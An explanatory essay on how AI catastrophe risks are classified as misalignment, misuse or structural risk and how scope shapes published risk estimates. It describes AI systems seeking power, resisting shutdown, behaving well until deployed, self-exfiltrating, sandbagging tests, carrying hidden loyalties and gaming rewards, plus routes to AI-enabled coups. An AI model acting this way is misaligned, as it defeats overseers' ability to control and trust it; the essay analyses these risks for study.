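# Classifying AI catastrophes as misalignment, misuse or structural risk, and what it does to risk estimates

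## Misalignment, misuse and structural risk, and how an estimate adds them up

People who build, study or forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often state a probability that the technology will end in catastrophe. This figure is informally called p(doom), but "doom" has no agreed definition. One person may mean that AI systems pursue their own aims and overpower humanity. Another may also count a pandemic that terrorists design with the help of AI, a dictatorship that AI keeps in power permanently, or a slow decline in which people lose their say over the economy and the state. Estimates vary widely, and they may differ partly because people count different things. Working out how much of the variation this explains requires naming the causes and outcomes and adding them up carefully.

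### Accidents, misuse and the longer causal chain

An older scheme sorts the harms of a technology by whether anybody meant them. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considered self-replicating microscopic machines that could destroy the biosphere. He listed their release by a malicious person, a deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, separately from their accidental release. He added that the two can overlap, since states that turn such machines into weapons may be unable to avoid a serious risk of accidents. For AI, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. In their hypothetical example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none.

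Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called the split into accidents and misuse a prevailing approach in the field and argued that it misses a great deal. In their view, both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. The remedies therefore focus on that step too, such as keeping malicious people away from the technology or making engineers more careful. In many situations, they argue, changing any one agent's behaviour would have little effect on the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

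Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the European railways helped cause and widen the war. Mobilization timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or hardly at all, and governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves had little room to wait. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as their builders intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the example only has to be possible to show a kind of harm that the two older categories leave out. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made submarines and missiles easier to track, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed might not involve any AI system.

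Incentives can also affect how AI systems behave. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. They write that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

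The federal investigators' findings support part of this account. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) reported that the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact. But the system determined that it needed to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before impact, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). Uber told the investigators that it had disabled emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", an engineering reason that doesn't mention competitors. The investigators later found that the software had also failed to recognise Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). So the crash was an accident in the older sense, and competitive pressure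 probably helped to cause it. Classifying it under a single heading requires deciding which cause was the main one.

### Names for causes and names for outcomes

Three terms in this debate refer to causes. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *Misuse* means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, and the system does roughly what they want. *Structural risk* is the risk of harm from incentives, competition or changed social conditions, rather than mainly from one malicious user or one malfunctioning system.

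Other schemes draw the lines a little differently, which can move a catastrophe from one column to another. Google DeepMind's scheme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks, splits the old accident category into misalignment and mistakes (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). Harm counts as misalignment only if the system in some sense knows it is acting against the developer's intent. Harm that the system could not foresee is a mistake, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Shah, Irpan and colleagues judge severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already works well against mistakes. The example below therefore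 has no column for them.

Shah and colleagues also define misuse more narrowly than the definition above, counting only use against the developer's intent. If the head of an AI company used the company's own model to seize a government, the wider definition would count it as misuse but theirs would not. For structural risk, they follow the 2019 reasoning and include harms that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

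Structural risk is difficult to treat as a category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, presents it primarily as a perspective that can also be applied to accidents and misuse. On that reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of the total risk is structural, because incentives play some part in nearly every case. The question can be answered once there is a rule for what belongs in the category. The rule used here is to classify each catastrophe by its main cause, though it is disputed whether every catastrophe has one.

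The remaining terms name outcomes. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world, whether or not people survive. In an *AI-enabled power grab*, a person or small group uses AI to seize control of a state or the world illegitimately. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without a sudden seizure of control. *Extinction*, the strictest outcome, means that no human remains alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a disaster could kill billions without causing extinction.

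*Existential catastrophe* covers more than extinction. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity never reaches a mature level of technology, reaches it in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reaches it with good prospects and then permanently ruins them. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that began on Earth, so a change in the human species through evolution or technology need not count as a loss.

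Because the harm must be permanent, a power grab is an existential catastrophe only if nobody can ever undo it or repair the damage. In his earlier paper, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise count gradual disempowerment only where people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back, though those people may still be numerous and prosperous.

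The same cause can lead to different outcomes. Misaligned systems might kill everyone or rule over survivors, and misuse might end in a dictatorship or in extinction. To interpret a probability estimate, readers need to know its *scope*, meaning the outcomes, causes and period its author included.

### Adding the categories

If someone sorts the possible catastrophes so that each falls under exactly one heading, the headings are mutually exclusive, and the probability of a catastrophe under any of them is the sum of their separate probabilities. The numbers in the following example are all invented, and they cover only permanent losses up to 2100.

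| | Misaligned takeover | Human power grab | Extinction through misuse | Gradual disempowerment | What the person counts | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4% | 6% | 2% | 8% | Misaligned takeover | 4% |
| Bruno | 4% | 6% | 2% | 8% | All four | 20% |
| Clara | 14% | 2% | 2% | 2% | All four | 20% |
| David | 20% | 6% | 2% | 8% | Misaligned takeover | 20% |

*All figures are invented.*

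Anna and Bruno agree on how likely each outcome is. Anna reports 4% because she counts only misaligned takeover, while Bruno includes three other categories and reports 4 + 6 + 2 + 8 = 20%. Printing the two totals side by side would make Bruno look five times as worried as Anna, though they would give the same number if they answered the same question.

Adding the categories gives the right total only if they don't overlap. Plotters might, for instance, seize a state with the help of an AI system that later overthrows them. If Bruno gives that future a 1% probability and includes it under both takeover and power grab, he has counted it twice and his total should be 19%. In general, the probability of A or B is the probability of A plus the probability of B minus the probability of both. Published categories overlap too. Shah and colleagues call their own risk areas "neither mutually exclusive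 nor exhaustive", and mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the laboratory. Bruno can correct his total by assigning each overlapping case to a single category, for example according to who rules at the end.

Risks with overlapping causes can still be added if the events themselves are separate. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point with a different division, between futures that contain a civilization-scale catastrophe and futures that do not. No future can be both. The probability of the first branch is the probability of such a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a permanent loss accompanies it. The second branch covers cases such as gradual disempowerment without any disaster. They give no figures, but Bruno's would fit. If his first three categories all involve a catastrophe, a 30% chance of one and a 40% chance of permanent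 loss given that catastrophe make 12%, and gradual disempowerment adds the other 8%.

The table also has no column for an unintended nuclear war that AI made more likely by destabilizing deterrence. If Bruno thinks such a war could end humanity's prospects, his full total is above 20%. Someone would have to ask him whether he does before comparing his total with anyone else's.

A question about outcomes alone, such as the chance of extinction, can involve several columns. Suppose Anna believes that half of all misaligned takeovers would kill everyone, and that power grabs and gradual disempowerment would not. Her probability of extinction is then 4%, with 2% from takeover and 2% from misuse. Her probability of misaligned takeover is also 4%, but the two figures cover different sets of futures.

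### Apparent agreement and real disagreement

Bruno and Clara both count all four categories and both report a total of 20%, but the only category on which they agree is extinction through misuse. Clara thinks misaligned takeover is more than three times as likely as Bruno does, and gradual disempowerment a quarter as likely. Bruno would presumably worry most about institutions, and Clara about the AI systems themselves.

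Anna and David report 4% and 20%, the same two totals as Anna and Bruno, but this time the disagreement is real. Both count only misaligned takeover, and David thinks it is five times as likely as Anna does. Clarifying their terms would not resolve this, because they differ about what AI systems will do or about how well people will control them. A reader who saw only the totals could not tell this pair from Anna and Bruno.

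Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. To detect one, he bars the word and sees whether the parties can still find something to disagree about that was part of the original dispute. With "doom" barred, Anna and Bruno can go through the four columns and find nothing to disagree about, so their dispute is verbal. Anna and David still disagree about the first column. Agreement can also be merely verbal, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it, as Bruno and David do when they both say that the risk of doom is 20%. Chalmers allows that some verbal questions have serious practical consequences, such as what counts as murder in law, and the question of what to count as doom may be one of them.

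Many disputes are only partly verbal, and no single figure gives the share of a disagreement that comes from scope, because that share depends on which question both people answer. Anna reports 4%, counting only misaligned takeover, and Clara reports 20%, counting all four categories, a gap of 16 points. If both estimated misaligned takeover alone, Clara would answer 14% and the gap would be 10 points. If both counted all four categories, Anna would also answer 20% and there would be no gap. A broad question can therefore hide large differences that happen to cancel out.

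The test for real estimates is therefore to compare their figures for each category before their totals, using the same outcome, cause and period. If two people give similar figures in every category but different totals, the totals differ in scope. If their figures differ within a category, they disagree about the size of that risk, even if their totals match. Some people publish only a total and do not explain what it includes. Their estimates can't be compared this way, and the total alone is poor evidence of agreement or disagreement.

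## The case for counting only misaligned AI

Some of the best-known estimates of AI risk cover roughly what Anna counts in the example above, a takeover by misaligned systems, and exclude war, terrorism and dictatorship. The case for this scope is that misalignment is a new kind of cause and needs its own technical remedies. Combining it with older dangers in one total also obscures whether alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, is hard. People can choose this scope without believing that the other dangers are small.

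### A new kind of cause

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns with losing control of an AI system that plans ahead and has the wrong objectives. The damage from a crash or meltdown may be enormous, but it is passive. Contamination from a reactor, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. The AI system would be working against the people who want to stop it, possibly with more skill than they have.

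An AI system could seek power even if nobody gave it that goal. Money, computing capacity and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computing. The pattern has exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to do nothing, and philosophers dispute how well it fits the goals that real systems will have.

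Carlsmith narrows the worry further, to AI systems that seek power. A system that goes wrong without seeking power can do only as much harm as its existing powers allow, and it won't resist correction. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain the harm before it became existential.

Terrorists also hide their plans and adapt to defences, so active opposition alone does not separate misalignment from misuse. The two differ in who wants the harm. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, they still control the system, and defenders have to deal with them. In a misaligned takeover, the developers may want to stop the system but be unable to.

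### Different remedies

Carlsmith writes that developers can try to keep a capable system from seeking power by controlling its objectives, its capabilities or its circumstances. Each of these is difficult for reasons unrelated to malicious users. Penalizing a system for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. A sufficiently capable system may also recognize what its testers want to see and behave well until it is deployed.

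These techniques would do little against misuse, where the system already does roughly what its user wants. Making it more faithful to that user would only make it more useful for causing harm. Misuse calls for decisions about who may use a system and which requests it should refuse. Remedies for different risks can also conflict. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that some risks favour restricting access to the most capable models, while the danger of concentrated power may favour distributing them more widely. Sceptics also find the separation useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to transform society over decades, analyses accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment separately before drawing conclusions about what to do.

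The separation is not complete, because closely monitoring what a system does could catch both a misaligned system and a criminal user. According to Carlsmith, Andrew Critch has argued for concentrating on settings where many people and many AI systems interact. Carlsmith disagrees, writing that he would feel substantially better about the situation if people could reliably align AI systems with the intentions of a single designer or group.

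If the remedies differ, people deciding how much to spend on alignment research need to know the size of the risk from misalignment alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone puts misaligned takeover at 5% and all other AI catastrophes at 15%. If strong new evidence that alignment is easy cuts the first estimate to 1%, that estimate falls by four fifths, but the total falls only from 20% to 16%. A treaty that made war less likely could lower the total by the same amount, even if nobody had learned anything about alignment.

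### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is the most explicit model of a narrow estimate. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And that model is good enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but lacks the third property because it models only the game.

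His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
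| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

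*The probabilities are Carlsmith's. The last column multiplies them and rounds the result.*

The third and fifth premises reduce the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions. He is less sure that it will be difficult to build one that behaves acceptably in the conditions it actually meets. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and companies would have reasons to avoid systems that could expose them to lawsuits or public anger. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of disempowering everyone. People might well respond in time after a disaster of that size.

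Of the six, the third most directly concerns whether alignment is hard. Several of the others depend on markets, governments and how cautious companies are, so Carlsmith's final 5% reflects more than technical difficulty, even though it leaves out misuse. His 40% for the third is a better guide to how hard he thinks alignment is.

In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not revise the individual premises. Greater confidence in the first premise, that the technology will arrive, could not explain the whole increase, because even certainty about it would raise the overall estimate only to about 8%. Doubling the probability of the third premise to 80% would be enough by itself, and so would smaller increases in several premises.

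Both figures predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the report's main example of a language model is the much earlier GPT-3. Carlsmith was also unsure of the figures when he wrote them. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he put the low end at 0.1% when he discussed the draft online. He admitted that he talked about the subject mostly with people who were already worried about it.

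In that discussion, under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter objected that a 5% estimate means being 95% confident that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. The commenter found this far too confident and suspected the method. People rarely give any single step a probability close to 100%, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower estimate. Because of this problem, Carlsmith added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. But he replied that not breaking a claim into steps can make the estimate too high, because it can hide how many separate things must go wrong.

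### What the 5% leaves out

Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because some could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity, and a system that doesn't meet his definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the online discussion he conceded that accidental deployment and curiosity might account for as much as half of the risk, which would mean adding about five points.

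He also excludes whole classes of catastrophe. As in the Google DeepMind scheme, mistakes don't count as misalignment, for example when a system loses its owner's money by misjudging a share price. He also doesn't consider whether the designers' intentions were good. In one of his examples, Bob cares only about making paper clips and builds Fred, who shares that single goal. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob, however bad this is for everyone else. By the same reasoning, a system that loyally helped a general overthrow a government would be aligned with the general, so the estimate would exclude the coup.

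Carlsmith's estimate of misaligned takeover includes both a sudden revolt by one machine and scenarios in which many systems compete with each other while people lose out. These systems could gain much of their influence peacefully, by providing goods and services that people value. Competition among companies and governments also raises the estimate, because Carlsmith expects the less responsible ones to deploy risky systems first, which puts pressure on the others to follow. Another classification scheme could count these competitive incentives as structural risk.

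### Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that each of several dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His total is one in six. As Fodor (2020) summarises it, about ten percentage points of that come from unaligned AI and another three from engineered pandemics. Ord warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so his 1 in 10 for AI is compatible with a true risk of anything from about 3% to 30%.

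Engineered pandemics have their own line in Ord's table, at 1 in 30. A pandemic that terrorists designed with the help of AI would naturally count toward that estimate rather than the one for AI. When Ord revisited the table in a talk almost four years later, he too treated language models that help people engineer pathogens as part of the risk from pandemics. He also said that none of his estimates had changed much, and that developments in AI had not clearly raised or lowered the risk.

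It is unclear exactly which risks the table's AI line covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table, notes that Ord does not define "unaligned" precisely. His chapter mostly describes an AI system seizing control of the future, which he considers the most plausible route to catastrophe. But it also mentions a gradual shift to a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, and the table has no separate line for either. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes them, his estimate for a takeover alone must be lower; otherwise, his estimate for all AI risk must be higher. He might also have thought them too unlikely to list, but this is doubtful, according to the commentary, because the table includes a danger with odds of one in a billion.

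Dictatorship raises a similar problem. Ord put dystopian scenarios under "other anthropogenic risks", at 1 in 50 for the whole group, and a permanent tyranny that relied on AI might belong there. His table is therefore weaker evidence than Carlsmith's report of how likely one person thinks one kind of catastrophe is. The estimates also cover different periods, with Carlsmith's ending in 2070 and Ord's around 2120, although Carlsmith cited Ord's as 10% by 2100 when he listed other people's estimates in the online discussion.

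### Optimists who count the same thing

Excluding some kinds of catastrophe lowers a risk estimate, which might explain why some optimists' estimates are low. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use a narrow scope. Their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) puts the risk at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk in the ...". Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, describes this figure as the probability of human extinction due to AI. The essay's wording is a little broader. A passage in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply, shows that it covers loss of control leading to extinction "or a similarly catastrophic 'AI takeover'".

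Their reasons concern alignment. Developers can inspect and change every number inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain. They can also reset the system's memory and repeat an experiment at will. Belrose and Pope also argue that training would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because the parts of the system that maintained the plan could be put to better use on its task. These arguments don't address what a well-controlled system might do for a malicious owner, and Belrose later confirmed that the 1% excludes misuse. In the comments below Byrnes's post, Belrose argued separately and more tentatively about misuse, saying that decent people have kept dangerous people more or less in check for millennia and that AI would perhaps favour defence slightly over attack. Belrose had not consulted Pope about this and said only that the probability of doom from somebody's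 unilateral action was far below 50%.

Belrose and Pope's 1% is a low estimate of the risk of catastrophic AI takeover, but it doesn't cover the other ways AI could turn out badly. Byrnes thinks it is too low for takeover itself. Even if controlling AI has an easy technical solution, he argues, people may not use it. Someone may deliberately build a system that strongly pursues a particular result, to make money, win a war or see what happens. He thinks a catastrophic takeover is likely even if an easy solution exists, and that nobody who considers the question carefully could put the chance that one will ever happen as low as 1%.

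The other critical reply also sets AI-enabled bioterrorism aside. Its author still wrote in the comments that there is about an 80% chance everyone will die, mainly because developers will build a superintelligent system they do not understand. Neither that figure nor the 1% has a stated deadline, so the two may not be exactly comparable. But both are about AI systems that people fail to control, and adding or removing misuse would not make them agree.

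Bales and colleagues state their scope unusually clearly. They discuss risk intrinsic to certain kinds of AI systems and set aside human error and malicious misuse, adding that this "isn't to say that the latter kinds of risks are smaller". Readers therefore can't fairly take the omission of terrorism to mean that its risk is low.

### When a narrow figure passes for the whole

Readers often see a risk estimate without the sentence that limits its scope. For example, Bales and colleagues write that Carlsmith "estimates that an AI catastrophe is >10% likely by 2070". This is clear in their article because they have just said that they are discussing catastrophe from the sources they cover. Quoted alone, it sounds like an estimate of the total risk of AI catastrophe.

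The mistake can affect what people worry about. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people find it implausible that a superintelligent system would go rogue, and wrongly conclude that AI poses no existential risk. He thinks the basic danger is that such systems would confer power and make it easy for people to create dangerous technologies. Someone who heard only that the risk was 1% would miss that danger. The commenter who questioned Carlsmith's 5% had a related complaint about cautious public estimates, that readers remember the lowest number they are given.

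Defenders of the narrow scope can answer that narrow estimates should be labelled better. Someone who has studied alignment for years may have no considered view about bioterrorism or coups, and adding guesses about them would broaden the total without making it better informed. A labelled narrow figure is also easier to check. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims came true. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks his argument into separate claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that capable misaligned systems will seek power. Researchers can look for evidence on either of these long before any catastrophe.

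Such checks have limits. Carlsmith says his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. If early systems lie to people or break out of test environments, he would treat that as important evidence that alignment is hard. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence, because a more capable system may be better at knowing what researchers are looking for. If no catastrophe has happened by 2070, that will not show that the 5% estimate was wrong.

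Much of the advantage also comes from dividing the risk into parts, which a broad estimate can do too. Publishing separate figures for takeover, misuse and structural harm lets critics test the takeover figure just as easily, and readers who want a total can still have one. The argument from testability, though strong against a single unexplained total, is much weaker against a broad estimate itemised in this way.

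## The case for counting deliberate human use, including seizures of power

Carlsmith's 5% estimate does not include a coup in which a general overthrows a government with AI systems that do exactly what he tells them. People who favour a wider scope think any estimate of AI risk should include it, because the general could not have succeeded without the technology, and citizens could lose their freedom for good whether or not the systems obeyed their owner. Similarly, people who estimate the risk of nuclear war count deliberate launches as well as accidental ones.

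Many people also seem to understand the phrase "AI risk" this way. In the comments on Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader wrote that the public naturally assumes the main danger is bad actors using AI for evil. Byrnes, who also disputed Belrose and Pope's 1%, wrote there that newcomers keep assuming he means an AI system whose owners wanted it to kill people, even after he has corrected them many times. They may think that an estimate covering only misalignment includes the danger they fear most.

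Krueger wanted to keep the discussion on human extinction because talk of other unsavoury uses easily becomes political and makes cooperation harder. This is a reason for counting only extinction as a catastrophe, but it doesn't justify leaving out human causes, since people could also cause extinction on purpose.

### Mass harm and lasting control

Misuse covers two different kinds of catastrophe. People might use AI to kill on a huge scale, through weapons or war, or a few people might use it to seize and keep power, possibly without killing many.

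In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, separates misalignment from two kinds of misuse. As an analogy for powerful AI, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He sorts the dangers into five categories, the first three of which concern security. "Autonomy risks" come from what the newcomers might do for reasons of their own, and correspond roughly to misalignment. In "misuse for destruction", they follow instructions, like a country of mercenaries whom terrorists could hire. In "misuse for seizing power", a dictator or a rogue company controls them and uses them to dominate everyone else.

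Amodei argues that the ability and the motive to cause large-scale destruction rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague usually has years of training, a promising career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions, such as the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the American anthrax attacks of 2001, but Amodei thinks contagious weapons were beyond even these people. An AI system that guided an ordinary person through the whole process would give the ability to people who already have the motive. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

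Amodei thinks the best objection is that disturbed people may not choose this method, because an attack might infect the attacker and could take months of patient preparation. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible. But over a few years, with millions of potential attackers, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions.

Amodei worries more about seizures of power. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and those people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. AI systems might have no such limits. If one country's military controlled far better AI than any other military, the rest of the world might be unable to defend itself. He adds that a balance of power between several countries would not protect their citizens, because each government could still use AI to repress its own population.

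In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin also separates war from lasting totalitarianism, but he considers war the bigger threat. He rates the severity of war as high and its plausibility as moderate. He rates the plausibility of totalitarianism as low, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism, though more likely, would not be existential. Martin acknowledges that these ratings are initial intuitions.

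The two rankings are hard to compare because their categories differ. Amodei's destruction category covers destruction by individuals and small groups, so a war of conquest falls under seizing power. Martin classes it as war, and puts a terrorist attack with AI-enhanced weapons under "decay", together with the breakdown of institutions. So even if two people both count misuse, their figures for one part of it may cover different events.

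Many catastrophes of either kind would not be existential, because dictatorships can fall and humanity would probably recover even from a plague that killed millions. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in known life. Existing organisms might be unable to digest mirror organisms, which could then spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. He notes that scientists are very unsure whether anyone could create such organisms and what they would do.

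Amodei begins his discussion of misuse by supposing that the problem of autonomy has been solved. This assumption affects how the categories add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that Eva and Frank both see a 10% chance of a permanent human dictatorship if AI systems stay under human control. Eva puts misaligned takeover at 10%, so dictatorship adds a tenth of the remaining 90%, or 9 points, to her total. Frank puts takeover at 80%, so dictatorship adds only 2 points to his. Frank's overall figure for dictatorship is less than a quarter of Eva's, even though they agree on how likely it is if humans keep control of AI.

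One reader of *The Adolescence of Technology* reasoned much as Frank does, that misalignment was so bad and so hard to solve that bad actors were not a great worry. The reader accepted that they might become a problem immediately if somebody solved it. A low estimate for misuse can therefore reflect pessimism about alignment rather than confidence in people. This reasoning fits dictatorship better than terrorism, since a terrorist might do enormous harm with a system far too weak to take over the world.

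### Not worried about AI, but worried about people

Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, holds nearly the opposite view to Frank's. His VentureBeat column, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), appeared on 21 September after several weeks of alarming news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade.

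Franzen doesn't share this fear because he believes that any AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its continued existence. If he is wrong, he thinks people could fight back with many tools, including equally powerful AI systems. He is more worried about some humans using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans", and he sees a much higher risk that people will train and deploy AI systems for destructive missions.

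Franzen worries little about one category of AI risk and a good deal about another, though he gives no probability for either. Anyone who read only the headline would count him as a sceptic about AI risk in general. If asked about all AI catastrophes, he would probably sound closer to Hubinger, but they would still disagree about the AI systems themselves.

Franzen's reasons are also open to challenge. A system can understand what people value without caring about it, so intelligence alone is weak evidence of goodwill. Amodei's answer to the argument about friendly AI systems is that companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may all fail together, and that even a few hostile ones might use weapons that favour the attacker.

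### How AI could replace a dictator's helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a few people could take control. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

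Advanced AI could make all these people unnecessary. The argument assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that existing systems fell far short of this. With such systems, a small group could avoid needing other people's cooperation in three ways.

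The most direct way to seize power with AI is to replace people with systems that are openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, an army buys robots during a crisis with a rival power. The manufacturers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the army buys them. A head of state who is formally commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask for obedience, and fear of the rival discourages delay.

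AI systems could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could replace its human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually the army could deploy systems that pass its security tests but would act for him on his command. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. A hidden loyalty would be especially hard to find if the company's AI were much better than anything its inspectors had.

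Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. Rising costs or a government decision to centralise development could leave only one or two leading projects. Once AI systems do the research, senior managers may no longer need to give their staff access to the best models. They could also tell a model to do badly on tests, so that outsiders don't learn how capable it is.

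These advantages reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI systems can build hidden loyalties into later ones, and a leader with exclusive access to an AI highly skilled at political strategy can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI. A leader could give orders to forces loyal to him, someone who secretly controls the army's systems could activate them, or an outsider could hack them. Someone could also build a private robot army in secret, which is the only route that doesn't require the state to have deployed military AI first. Automating part of the army might be enough, since a few battalions have carried out successful coups in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening.

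AI could also help with traditional coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Plotters might hack an AI adviser that most officers rely on and use it to tell all of them at the same time that the coup already has the army's support.

The loss could then become permanent. The new ruler could replace even close allies with machines, and strikes would lose much of their force once AI did the work. People who seized power in the country that leads in AI might gain control over the rest of the world, and could then use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. An online post that introduced the report, also called *AI-enabled coups*, describes the risk as comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected.

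The argument is stronger on how such a coup could work than on how likely it is. History supports the claim that rulers need helpers, but the claim that machines will replace those helpers is a forecast. Armies have good reason to test what they buy and to avoid giving one person control of everything. Forethought believes countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels. These include buying military AI from several suppliers, dividing command over it and auditing models for hidden loyalties. But it warns that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power.

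### Hidden loyalties and failed dictators

A system with a hidden loyalty to one person is hard to classify, because whether it counts as misaligned depends on which developers and users one has in mind. If a company head plants the loyalty and an army buys the system, it does what the company head intended, but it pursues an aim that the army and most of the engineers who built it never intended.

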